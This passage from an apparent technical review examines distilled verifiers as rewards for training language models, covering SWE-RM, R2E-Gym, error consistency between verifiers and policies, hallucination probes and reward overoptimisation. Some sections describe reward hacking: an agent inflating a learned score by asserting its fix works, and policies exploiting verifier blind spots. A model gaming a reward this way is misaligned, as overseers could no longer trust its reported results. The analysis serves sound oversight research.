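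Above about 20,000 examples, more attempts generally helped. The gains in selection levelled off beyond 25,000 examples, but calibration kept improving for longer. ECE was 0.481 with 500 examples and about a seventh of that with 100,000, and the scores of correct and incorrect attempts also moved further apart. A team that stopped at 25,000 because selection had stopped improving might therefore end up with a worse reward than it would have had with more examples.

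By Shum and colleagues' count, two earlier verifiers for coding agents were trained on 2,636 and 3,321 examples. VeriFastScore used about 8,900 labelled responses, although each contained many separate verdicts, and the judge in VERITAS used 24,000 labels. Surrogates for docking can use far more because each label takes little compute. Luttens and colleagues tried training sets of 25,000 to a million labels and saw improvement across the whole range.

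The number of labels also affects when distillation pays for itself. At the prices assumed earlier, including ten cents per label, distillation would break even at about 30,000 scored responses with 25,000 labels, and at about 106,000 with 100,000 labels. The latter is half of the full run in Li and colleagues' study. It is less certain how many labels fact-checking needs, and there are also theoretical limits, but a few thousand is probably too few to train a reward model.

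The ratio of correct to incorrect training examples also matters. The next table compares verifiers trained on the same number of examples at different ratios and tested on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the stronger of two Qwen agents.

| Correct to incorrect | AUC | ECE | Problems solved by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
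| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

A ratio of 2:1 gave the best AUC and ECE, though 1:4 was slightly better at selection. For the weaker agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, 2:1 was best on all three measures. Shum and colleagues had too few correct examples to test higher ratios.

Most of the difference is in ECE, probably because correct attempts are much rarer in the training data than in the test data. At 1:8, only 11% of the training examples are correct, so the verifier learns to predict failure, but Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the test problems on a single attempt. The gap between these figures is 0.56, close to the measured ECE of 0.541. A team could correct much of the calibration error by rescaling the scores, without collecting new examples. Rescaling couldn't improve AUC, because it would leave the order of the attempts unchanged.

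Training on attempts from more than one agent also helped. A verifier trained on both Flash's and Claude's attempts had an AUC of 0.804 on Flash's attempts, compared with 0.785 when trained on Flash's alone and 0.778 when trained on Claude's alone. The results for Max were similar. None of these single changes moved AUC by more than about 0.04, so they don't readily explain the 0.095 gap between verifiers A and B. The differences between the two verifiers may have reinforced one another.

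The verifier also needs a context window long enough for the whole trajectory. With a 32,000-token window, it could score only 12.5% of Max's attempts, and the selected attempts solved 67.4% of the problems. With a 256,000-token window, it could score every attempt, and the share solved rose to 74.4%. Most attempts were between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long. Reading one of that length costs one to two cents at the token price assumed earlier, which is cheap but well above the tenth of a cent for Li and colleagues' factual reward.

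### What SWE-RM achieved as a reward

The final verifier, trained on about 100,000 examples, raised the share of problems that Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0% when it chose among 32 attempts, and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Shum and colleagues then used it to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent, which made 16 attempts at each problem. Their best reward adds the verifier's score s to the test result T:

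R = T + s

T is 1 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails and −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. Because the learned score s lies between 0 and 1, a patch that fails can't score higher than one that passes, and s only ranks patches with the same test result. It makes the most difference when all 16 attempts fail, since the tests alone would then give no signal. But in those groups, nothing corrects the verifier's mistakes.

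On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8%, against 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. The verifier alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination. Shum and colleagues also tested the agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
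|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone trained the agent about as well as the tests did, which is good evidence that a distilled verifier can replace its teacher in this setting. The combined reward did better and provides a more detailed signal, but it saves no test runs because every attempt still goes through the tests.

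The last row shows how much harm a bad verifier can do. This verifier was about as good at selection as SWE-RM, according to Shum and colleagues, but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. It was also trained on only 5,000 examples, all from Claude, so several differences could again explain the result.

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 problems, and the benchmark has since proved flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the problems it had audited had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. All the absolute scores are therefore doubtful, including those for selection. The ranking of the rewards is more reliable, because every agent was graded on the same tests and the combined reward also led on the other four benchmarks.

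### Combining test runs with a learned score

Before SWE-RM, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of verifier for choosing among an agent's attempts. The agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The run-based verifier couldn't use the benchmark's hidden tests, so a second agent wrote new ones. The verifier discarded patches that broke existing features, then ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed. The learned verifier was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that output YES or NO, as SWE-RM does.

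| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% |
| Generated tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone achieves a little under a third of the possible improvement, and together they achieve more than half because they fail for different reasons.

Generated tests often can't distinguish a correct patch from an incorrect one. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. In the date example, one patch might apply the full leap-year rule while another accepts 29 February in every year divisible by four. Both pass a test on 2024. Only a test on a year such as 1900, which wasn't a leap year, would show that the second patch is incorrect. Many generated tests also failed to reproduce the bug or rejected the correct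 solution, usually because the tests contained errors. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The learned verifier rarely produces ties because it gives almost every patch a different score. Its weakness is that it relies on what the agent writes about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained it on the patch alone, without the trajectory, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is gone. They also found that in one case where the model wrongly approved a patch, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

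The combined method first keeps the patches with the highest learned scores, then ranks them by the number of tests they pass, using the learned score to break ties. The first step removes some of the wrong patches that a faulty test would have favoured, and without it the result was 49.8%. As in docking, the learned model narrows the field and the more compute-intensive check mostly determines the final choice.

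More testing was also a better use of computing than more attempts. With 16 attempts, the result was 47.6%. Adding five attempts raised it to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

The agent in this comparison had already finished training, so it was not learning to raise the verifier's score. An agent trained with the learned score as its reward could raise it by claiming more confidently that its fix works. In the leap-year example, this would narrow the gap between the faulty patch's score and the correct one's without any change to the code.

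## Does a distilled verifier stay independent of the policy?

A verifier is most useful where the policy is wrong but confident. If the policy claims that the Lena flows out of Lake Baikal and the verifier makes the same mistake, the false claim earns full credit, however accurate the verifier is on other subjects. So it matters which errors a distilled verifier misses, as well as how many.

### What independence means

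Let T be whether a claim is true, B whether the policy takes it to be true, and V the verifier's verdict. The verifier is independent of the policy if

P(V = accept | T, B) = P(V = accept | T)

In other words, once we know whether a claim is true, knowing the policy's belief doesn't help us predict the verdict. The verifier therefore accepts false claims the policy is confident in no more often than false claims it guessed.

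A verifier's independence from the policy is separate from its accuracy. A coin toss is independent of the policy but useless as a verifier. A verifier that judges 95% of claims correctly is still strongly dependent on the policy if the other 5% are all false claims that the policy also treats as true.

Repeated sampling gives a workable estimate of the policy's belief, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a tester asks the policy 20 times which river drains Lake Baikal. The false answer "the Lena" is a confident error if the policy gives it 19 times, but a guess if the policy gives it six times and names various other rivers the rest of the time. A confident error that the verifier also accepts is a shared error.

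### Why agreement with the teacher can mislead

Developers often judge a distilled verifier by how well its verdicts match its teacher's, but close agreement can hide a loss of independence from the policy. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims and 300 are false, of which 200 are guesses and 100 are confident errors.

| Claims | Number | Teacher accepts | Distilled verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
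| True | 700 | 630 | 630 |
| False, guesses | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| False, confident errors | 100 | 10 | 70 |

If the two verifiers differ only on the 60 extra claims in the last row, they agree on 94% of all claims, but the distilled verifier accepts 90 false claims, three times as many as the teacher does.

Suppose the policy learns to drop every claim its verifier rejects. With the teacher as verifier, 30 of the remaining 660 claims are false, or 4.5%. With the distilled verifier, 90 of the remaining 720 are false, or 12.5%, and 70 of those 90 are confident errors. Training has removed most of the guesses and left mainly the errors the policy and the verifier share. The distilled verifier now accepts every false claim the policy makes, but it still agrees with the teacher on 92% of the claims.

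The example somewhat overstates what the teacher can do. With GRPO, if every answer in a group names the Lena, the error lowers all the scores by about the same amount. So even a perfect verifier can push the policy away from a confident error only if some answers in the group omit the claim or get it right.

Agreement with the teacher also can't distinguish this student from one whose mistakes are unrelated to the policy. A noisier student might accept 30% of the guesses and 30% of the confident errors, including all those that the teacher accepts. Like the first student, it would accept 90 false claims and agree with the teacher 94% of the time, but it would be independent of the policy.

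A measure called error consistency does separate them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe it as the overlap between two models' mistakes beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. To measure independence as defined above, we apply the formula only to the 300 false claims and count the policy as wrong on its confident errors and right on its guesses.

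Of 300 claims, the distilled verifier and the policy are both right about 180 and both wrong about 70, so their observed agreement, c_obs, is 250/300, or 0.83. Their accuracies are 0.70 and 0.67, so the agreement expected if their errors were independent, c_exp, is 0.57, and k is 0.62.

| Verifier | Agreement with teacher | False claims accepted | Error consistency with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
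| Teacher | – | 30 | 0 |
| Distilled verifier | 94% | 90 | 0.62 |
| Noisier student | 94% | 90 | 0 |

Goel and colleagues also propose CAPA, a refined version that uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. On multiple-choice questions, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

### Shared training data

Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models can learn the same error even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

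| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Choosing a verifier from another family helps only a little. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer adds about 7 percentage points to agreement and sharing an architecture about 8. Switching from a related model to an unrelated one would therefore lower agreement from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still three times the chance rate.

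Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from the models' training. Models can agree more often than chance because a question has one plausible wrong option and several absurd ones. An incorrect answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same option, but on others their choices were spread about as widely as random guesses. Unless the answer key is wrong, the cause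 of the agreement hardly matters for a verifier, because it will miss a false claim that misleads every model either way.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models averaged 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

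The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Similarity had more influence on judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, the size range of most distilled verifiers.

More accurate models may not solve this, because their errors tend to be more alike. On the HELM data, when two models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

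### Shared weights and the policy's own samples

A verifier fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the policy starts with the same knowledge and the same gaps. The HELM data give an idea of how strong this effect can be. A Llama language model and a model that appears to add vision to a closely related one chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99% of theirs, so a developer can't conclude from their names that two models are independent.

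In Li and colleagues' main runs, the policy and the truthfulness model both start from the same Qwen2.5 weights, which gives up some independence under the definition above. They chose this deliberately because the truthfulness score is meant to estimate whether a claim falls within the base model's reliable knowledge. They regard the risk of reinforcing the base model's mistakes as part of "an explicit trade-off between honesty and correctness".

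Like KLCF's truthfulness model, a verifier trained only on the policy's own samples can memorise the labels of recurring errors, but it may not learn the facts that make them false. For example, if the policy always names the Lena as the river that drains Lake Baikal, the samples never mention the Angara, which is the correct answer. The verifier may then learn to reject that sentence but accept the same error in a new form, such as "the Lena carries Baikal's water to the Arctic".

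The verifier can also learn to catch guesses by rejecting any claim the policy is uncertain about. In the invented example, this shortcut would correctly reject two thirds of the false claims without using any facts about lakes. Training rewards the verifier for finding this shortcut first, but it works only for guesses.

Some evidence suggests that the source of the samples matters little for average accuracy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of Mistral-Small-24B to find invented names, dates and citations. It did about equally well whether the training text came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUCs within 0.02. Shum and colleagues saw a similarly small benefit from mixing attempts from two coding agents. Neither result shows whether the verifiers missed the same confident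 errors, since average accuracy can stay the same while the individual mistakes change.

### Errors inherited from the teacher

The invented teacher accepted 10% of both guesses and confident errors, but real teachers may not accept both at the same rate. A language model still reads the search results, and when they are vague, it may fall back on what it learned in training. Li and colleagues' labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family as the policy, so the two may well share some factual errors.

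Obeso and colleagues labeled their training data with a teacher model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and measured how often it made mistakes. To test it, they rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The teacher found 729 of them, or 81%, and wrongly flagged 16% of the details left unchanged. On 50 details from real answers, its labels matched a human's 84% of the time.

The missed errors could reduce independence if most of them are claims that other language models would also accept, but the test doesn't show whether they are. It used errors that the researchers inserted, which may be easier or harder to catch than a policy's own confident errors. A team therefore needs to measure the teacher's independence as well as the distilled verifier's, or it might blame distillation for a weakness the teacher already had.

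### What a verifier can know without evidence

An evidence-free verifier can draw only on its pretraining and its teacher's labels, so it has to memorise the facts it will need. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, use a simple task to show how much a tool can reduce what a verifier has to store. The verifier sees an equation a + b = c and must say whether it is correct. Both a and b range from 0 to M − 1, and c ranges from 0 to 2M − 2, so the number of possible equations is

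M × M × (2M − 1), or roughly 2M³

For M = 1,000, that is about two billion. Kang and colleagues argue that without a tool, the information a nearly perfect verifier must memorise about its training data grows at least in proportion to M³. With a calculator that gives the right verdict, it needs to memorise none.

Addition is an awkward example because it follows a rule. A model with that rule built in would need no training data either, so the argument holds only if the model lacks the rule. Facts about geography are much better examples. A verifier can't infer the outlet of Lake Baikal from the outlets of other lakes, so it has to store the answer or look it up.

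Kang and colleagues also tested small models that check their own solutions, so the policy and the verifier start from the same weights. Even after training on the judgements of larger models, the verifiers had trouble with calculations and factual claims. A 1-billion-parameter Llama verifier became less accurate as the number of three-digit numbers in a calculation grew, but letting it write and run code removed most of the decline.

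In another experiment, a verifier chose among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A 1-billion-parameter verifier with a code-based filter did better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without the filter. The filter's benefit shrank as the verifier grew but didn't disappear. The filter helped most on problems that need exact arithmetic, but it made geometry results worse.

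The evidence for factual claims is weaker. On questions from three knowledge-heavy subjects, checking claims against three Wikipedia documents improved on the distilled verifier, though the gains were uneven. Documents that GPT-4o wrote for each question helped more, but they may contain the answer, and GPT-4o isn't truly an outside source. Because these experiments measured accuracy rather than independence, they show that a small model lacks many facts a tool can supply, but not that the policy gets the same facts wrong.

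### How much can labels correct?

The argument so far may understate the value of labels, which also bring in outside information. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, small models labelled the training data for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, more than three points above that of the small models that taught them. The larger models improved most when their teacher's mistakes differed from their own.

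The small model correctly answered some test questions that the large one would have got wrong even after training on the true labels. After training on the small model's labels, the large model answered 42% of these correctly. Some of those may be luck, since training runs vary, but the result suggests that a student can gain new knowledge from the labels. On unseen questions, however, the large models returned to their original answers more often than on the training questions. An evidence-free verifier may likewise correct the base model's errors where it has seen labels but repeat them elsewhere.

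A 2023 experiment shows what external labels add to training as a whole. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ranked pairs of answers in two ways and trained a policy to prefer the better answer in each pair. One ranking used FActScore with Wikipedia, and the other used only a model's confidence. To measure confidence, a program turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it 20 times, and used the most common answer's share as the score.

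This confidence score is nearly the opposite of an independent verifier. If the model names the Lena 19 times out of 20, that claim scores 0.95 even though it is false. The score can catch guesses but not confident errors, so the difference between the two rankings roughly shows what outside evidence contributes.

| Labels used in training | Correct facts, biographies | Wrong facts, biographies | Correct facts, medicine | Wrong facts, medicine |
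|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

*Average number of facts per answer, for policies based on Llama-2-7B.*

In the biographies, confidence labels and Wikipedia labels reduced errors by about the same amount, which suggests that most of the errors were guesses. All the subjects were well known, so this may not hold for obscure people. The Wikipedia labels also led to many more correct facts. In the medical answers, the Wikipedia labels removed noticeably more errors than the confidence labels. With the older Llama-1 as the policy, confidence labels increased the number of errors in these answers from 6.3 to 6.9, while Wikipedia labels reduced it to 4.5.

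The comparison has two weaknesses. First, FActScore supplied one set of labels and measured the results, which favours the policy trained on those labels. Human checkers confirmed that this policy had improved but didn't assess the policy trained on confidence scores. Second, the confidence scores always came from Llama-1, even when the policy was Llama-2, so they didn't exactly measure the policy's own confidence.

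In a more recent comparison, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with either KLCF or Intuitor, which rewards a policy for confidence in its own output. Intuitor raised FActScore by 4 points and KLCF raised it by 7. Rewarding confidence alone therefore produced a little over half of KLCF's improvement, presumably by removing guesses. The other 3 points are only a rough estimate of what the verified labels contributed, because the methods also differ in other ways.

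### What activations can reveal

If activations contain more than a model can put into words, as Prasad and colleagues argue, a probe might detect a false claim that the policy states firmly and repeats every time. Obeso and colleagues' comparison of their probes with semantic entropy allows a partial check. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they vary, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Tian and colleagues' confidence score does.

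| Method | Long answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with fine-tuned layers | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

*AUC on answers by Llama-3.3-70B.*

To see what these numbers imply for confident errors, suppose that a share s of false claims looks exactly like true claims to the probe. The probe ranks these claims above or below true ones at random, so even if it handles all the others perfectly,

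AUC = 1 − s/2

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 could therefore be completely unable to detect a fifth of the false claims, and Prasad and colleagues' classification probe, with an AUC of 0.94, could be unable to detect 12% of them, so neither figure shows that a probe catches confident errors.

The trivia result is more encouraging. At an AUC of 0.98, no more than about 4% of wrong answers can look exactly like correct ones to the probe. Semantic entropy did much worse on the same answers, which suggests that the model repeated many of its wrong answers consistently and that the probe still caught most of them. Mistakes in grouping the sampled answers, for example, may explain part of the gap. Short trivia answers are also easier to judge than long ones, and the probe's training data included trivia.

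Probes trained on labelled names, dates and similar details could also distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. This suggests that they detect doubt, a more general signal of correctness, and have not only learned which kinds of detail are risky. But solution length could explain part of the result, because a solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. Longer solutions therefore had more chances to score high, and they are probably also wrong more often.

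Obeso and colleagues also trained one probe for each of five models and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers by the probe's own model. When Llama reads an answer by Mistral, the probe uses Llama's activations, which can't directly show how unsure Mistral was. Most of what the probes detect must therefore be detectable by another model that reads the text.

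This result helps developers keep costs down, but it is less clear whether the verifier stays independent of the policy. Prasad and colleagues point out that the model supplying the activations can differ from the policy, and the small drop in AUC suggests that using a different model reduces accuracy only slightly. But the transfer may work so well because all five models are uncertain about the same obscure facts, in which case they may also make the same confident errors.

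The probes did better when a larger model read the text and worse when a larger model had written it. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model has not learned enough to recognise some of a large model's true claims. If so, a small verifier would penalise a stronger policy for true claims that the verifier cannot recognise. The probes on larger models also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

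Probes for invented details can also miss errors like the one in the Baikal example, where the lake and the Lena are both real and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues say that many factual errors are of this kind and that their method doesn't reliably identify them. Even in long answers containing errors the method does target, the best probe found only about 70% of those errors while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct details.

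### How to test for independence

A direct test would compare the verifier's acceptance rates for confident errors and guesses. It could work as follows:

1. Ask the policy each of several thousand factual questions 20 times.
2. Use reference answers to find the false claims. Those that appear at least 16 times count as confident errors, and those that appear fewer than eight times as guesses.
3. Run the teacher and the distilled verifier on both groups.
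4. Compare the acceptance rates and calculate error consistency with the policy.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and leaving out the cases in between makes the contrast clearer. With 100 claims in each group, a difference between 10% and 20% acceptance is only about twice its standard error, so 400 per group would be safer. At ten cents per check, running the teacher on 800 claims would cost about $80.

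Confident errors may be harder to detect than guesses, because a falsehood that the policy repeats every time is often plausible. Testing the verifier on a second policy from another family helps distinguish this difficulty from dependence. If the verifier accepts 40% of the confident errors from each policy, the errors are probably just difficult. If it accepts 70% from its own policy and 40% from the other, it shares something specific with its own policy. Evaluations should also report results by type of claim, because in Yue and Vance's experiments the grader's errors about whole categories did far more damage than its errors about single facts.

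Three further checks would show where a verifier's knowledge comes from:

- **Recent facts.** Testers can pair true claims about events after the verifier's training with false ones, such as the current and former holders of an office. An evidence-free verifier can't know which is right, and if the policy is equally out of date, they will probably share the error.
- **New entities.** Developers can leave every claim about certain people or places out of the verifier's training data. If it catches confident errors about Baikal but not about a lake it has no labels for, the labels taught it individual answers that don't carry over.
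- **Altered evidence.** For a verifier that reads evidence, testers can replace "Angara" with "Lena" in the supplied page. The verdict on the outlet should change. If it doesn't, the verifier is judging from memory.

The last check matters for VeriFastScore, whose training may have taught it to accept claims that its evidence doesn't support.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this full set of tests on a distilled verifier. Obeso and colleagues' comparison comes closest. It tests each of five verifiers on text from five models, but its AUCs don't separate guesses from confident errors. Splitting the same data by how consistently each model repeats its false claims would show whether another model's probe catches errors that the policy's own probe misses.

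## What happens when the policy is optimised against a distilled verifier?

Developers usually test a distilled verifier before training the policy against it, using outputs similar to those the verifier was trained on. Training then shifts the policy towards answers the verifier scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a distilled verifier has learned to accept every claim with an exact figure, because such claims are usually true. If 1% of the policy's claims contain an invented figure, this weakness lowers the verifier's accuracy by one percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice. But during training, answers with invented figures outscore the others in their group. If claims with invented figures eventually make up half of what the policy writes, at least half of the verifier's verdicts will be wrong, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

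Overoptimisation begins when further gains on the substitute reward stop raising the true reward or start lowering it. The collapse of the coding agent trained on a poorly calibrated version of SWE-RM may be an extreme case. The policy trained only on KLCF's truthfulness model lost nearly half of its recall, but this wasn't overoptimisation. The reward didn't measure recall, so the same loss would have happened with a perfect verifier.

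### True reward rises, then falls

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge the policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The setup is the same as distilling a teacher verifier into students, except that the teacher uses no tools.

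They then optimised a policy against each small model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small model picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Choosing among 1,000 answers takes 5.9 nats, and choosing among 60,000 takes 10.

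In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small model. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the small model's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. At 25 nats the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

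Random noise in the small model's scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, each extra point of score brings only 0.75 points of true reward, but the true reward still rises. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the small model badly overrating answers that become common only as the policy moves away from the training data.

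More labels and larger reward models both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but going through the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

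Gao and colleagues found that the usual precaution, a penalty on KL divergence, did not change the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore keep a policy from reaching the point where true reward starts to fall, but the developer needs some measure of true reward to locate that point. A KL divergence that is safe for best-of-n sampling also can't be used as a guide for reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain.

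### How much can more labels help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and proves it for a simplified model of training.

The model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution. A prompt makes some of these responses suitable and rules out the others. The starting policy picks a suitable response without knowing anything about the rewards. The trained policy has also seen a set of labels, each recording which of two responses is better. Its average gain over the starting policy is then at most

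Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where

- Δ is the average gain in true reward,
- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses,
- K is the KL budget, the average KL divergence allowed between the trained and starting policies,
- M is the number of labelled comparisons, and
- p is the chance that a response in the pool suits a given prompt, which stands for how far labels from one prompt help with another.

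The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the labels. Both always hold, so the lower one applies.

**The KL budget.** High rewards are rare under the starting policy, and making rare responses common uses up KL divergence. A standard inequality makes this exact. For any quantity f,

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log(average of eᶠ under the starting policy)

Let f be t times the gain in reward, where t is any positive number. Because the rewards are normally distributed, the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

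Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

**The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about the rewards of the others, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. The best it could possibly do is to pick the best labelled response that suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. If Z is the gain from that best response, or zero if they are all below average, then e to the power tZ is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all suitable labelled responses. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K:

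Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t now gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Because the number of labels appears inside both a logarithm and a square root, the ceiling rises very slowly. With p = 1 and a KL budget large enough not to matter:

| Labelled comparisons | log(1 + 2M) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.21 | 4.94σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.51 | 5.39σ |

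Going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 raises the ceiling by 11%. If a tool-grounded check costs ten cents per answer and each label requires checking two answers, the total cost rises from $2,000 to $20,000. Doubling the ceiling from 4.45σ would take about 80 quadrillion labels.

The second column also gives the largest useful KL budget. Under the theorem, a policy gains nothing from moving further than 9.9 nats with 10,000 labels, and ten times as many labels raise that limit by only 2.3 nats. The theorem allows for the best possible use of the labels, in which case the true reward levels off. A real reward model uses them imperfectly, so the true reward can fall as the policy moves further, as Gao and colleagues found.

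The actual gain may also be well below the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that a similar growth rate is achievable with M labels by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. With 10,000 labels, this ranks 141 responses, and the best of 141 normal draws is on average about 2.6σ above the mean. With 100,000 labels, it ranks 447, and the best is on average about 3.0σ above the mean. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling or how the achievable gain grows with M.

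The argument also applies to a teacher verifier that scores single responses. M scores then cover M responses instead of 2M, so the ceiling contains log(1 + pM), and 10,000 scores give a ceiling of 4.29σ instead of 4.45σ.

### Testing the formula

The model assumes that a label gives information only about the two responses in its pair. Real reward models generalise, so a ceiling based on the number of labelled responses may not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested whether the formula also describes trained models.

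Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the true reward. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, another Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained students on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawing the larger sets from more prompts. They then used each student to choose the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any n.

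For each setting, they fitted a curve of the form a + b√(log M) to ten students:

| Student | R² with exact labels | R² with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.95–0.96 |
| 4 billion | 0.97 | – |
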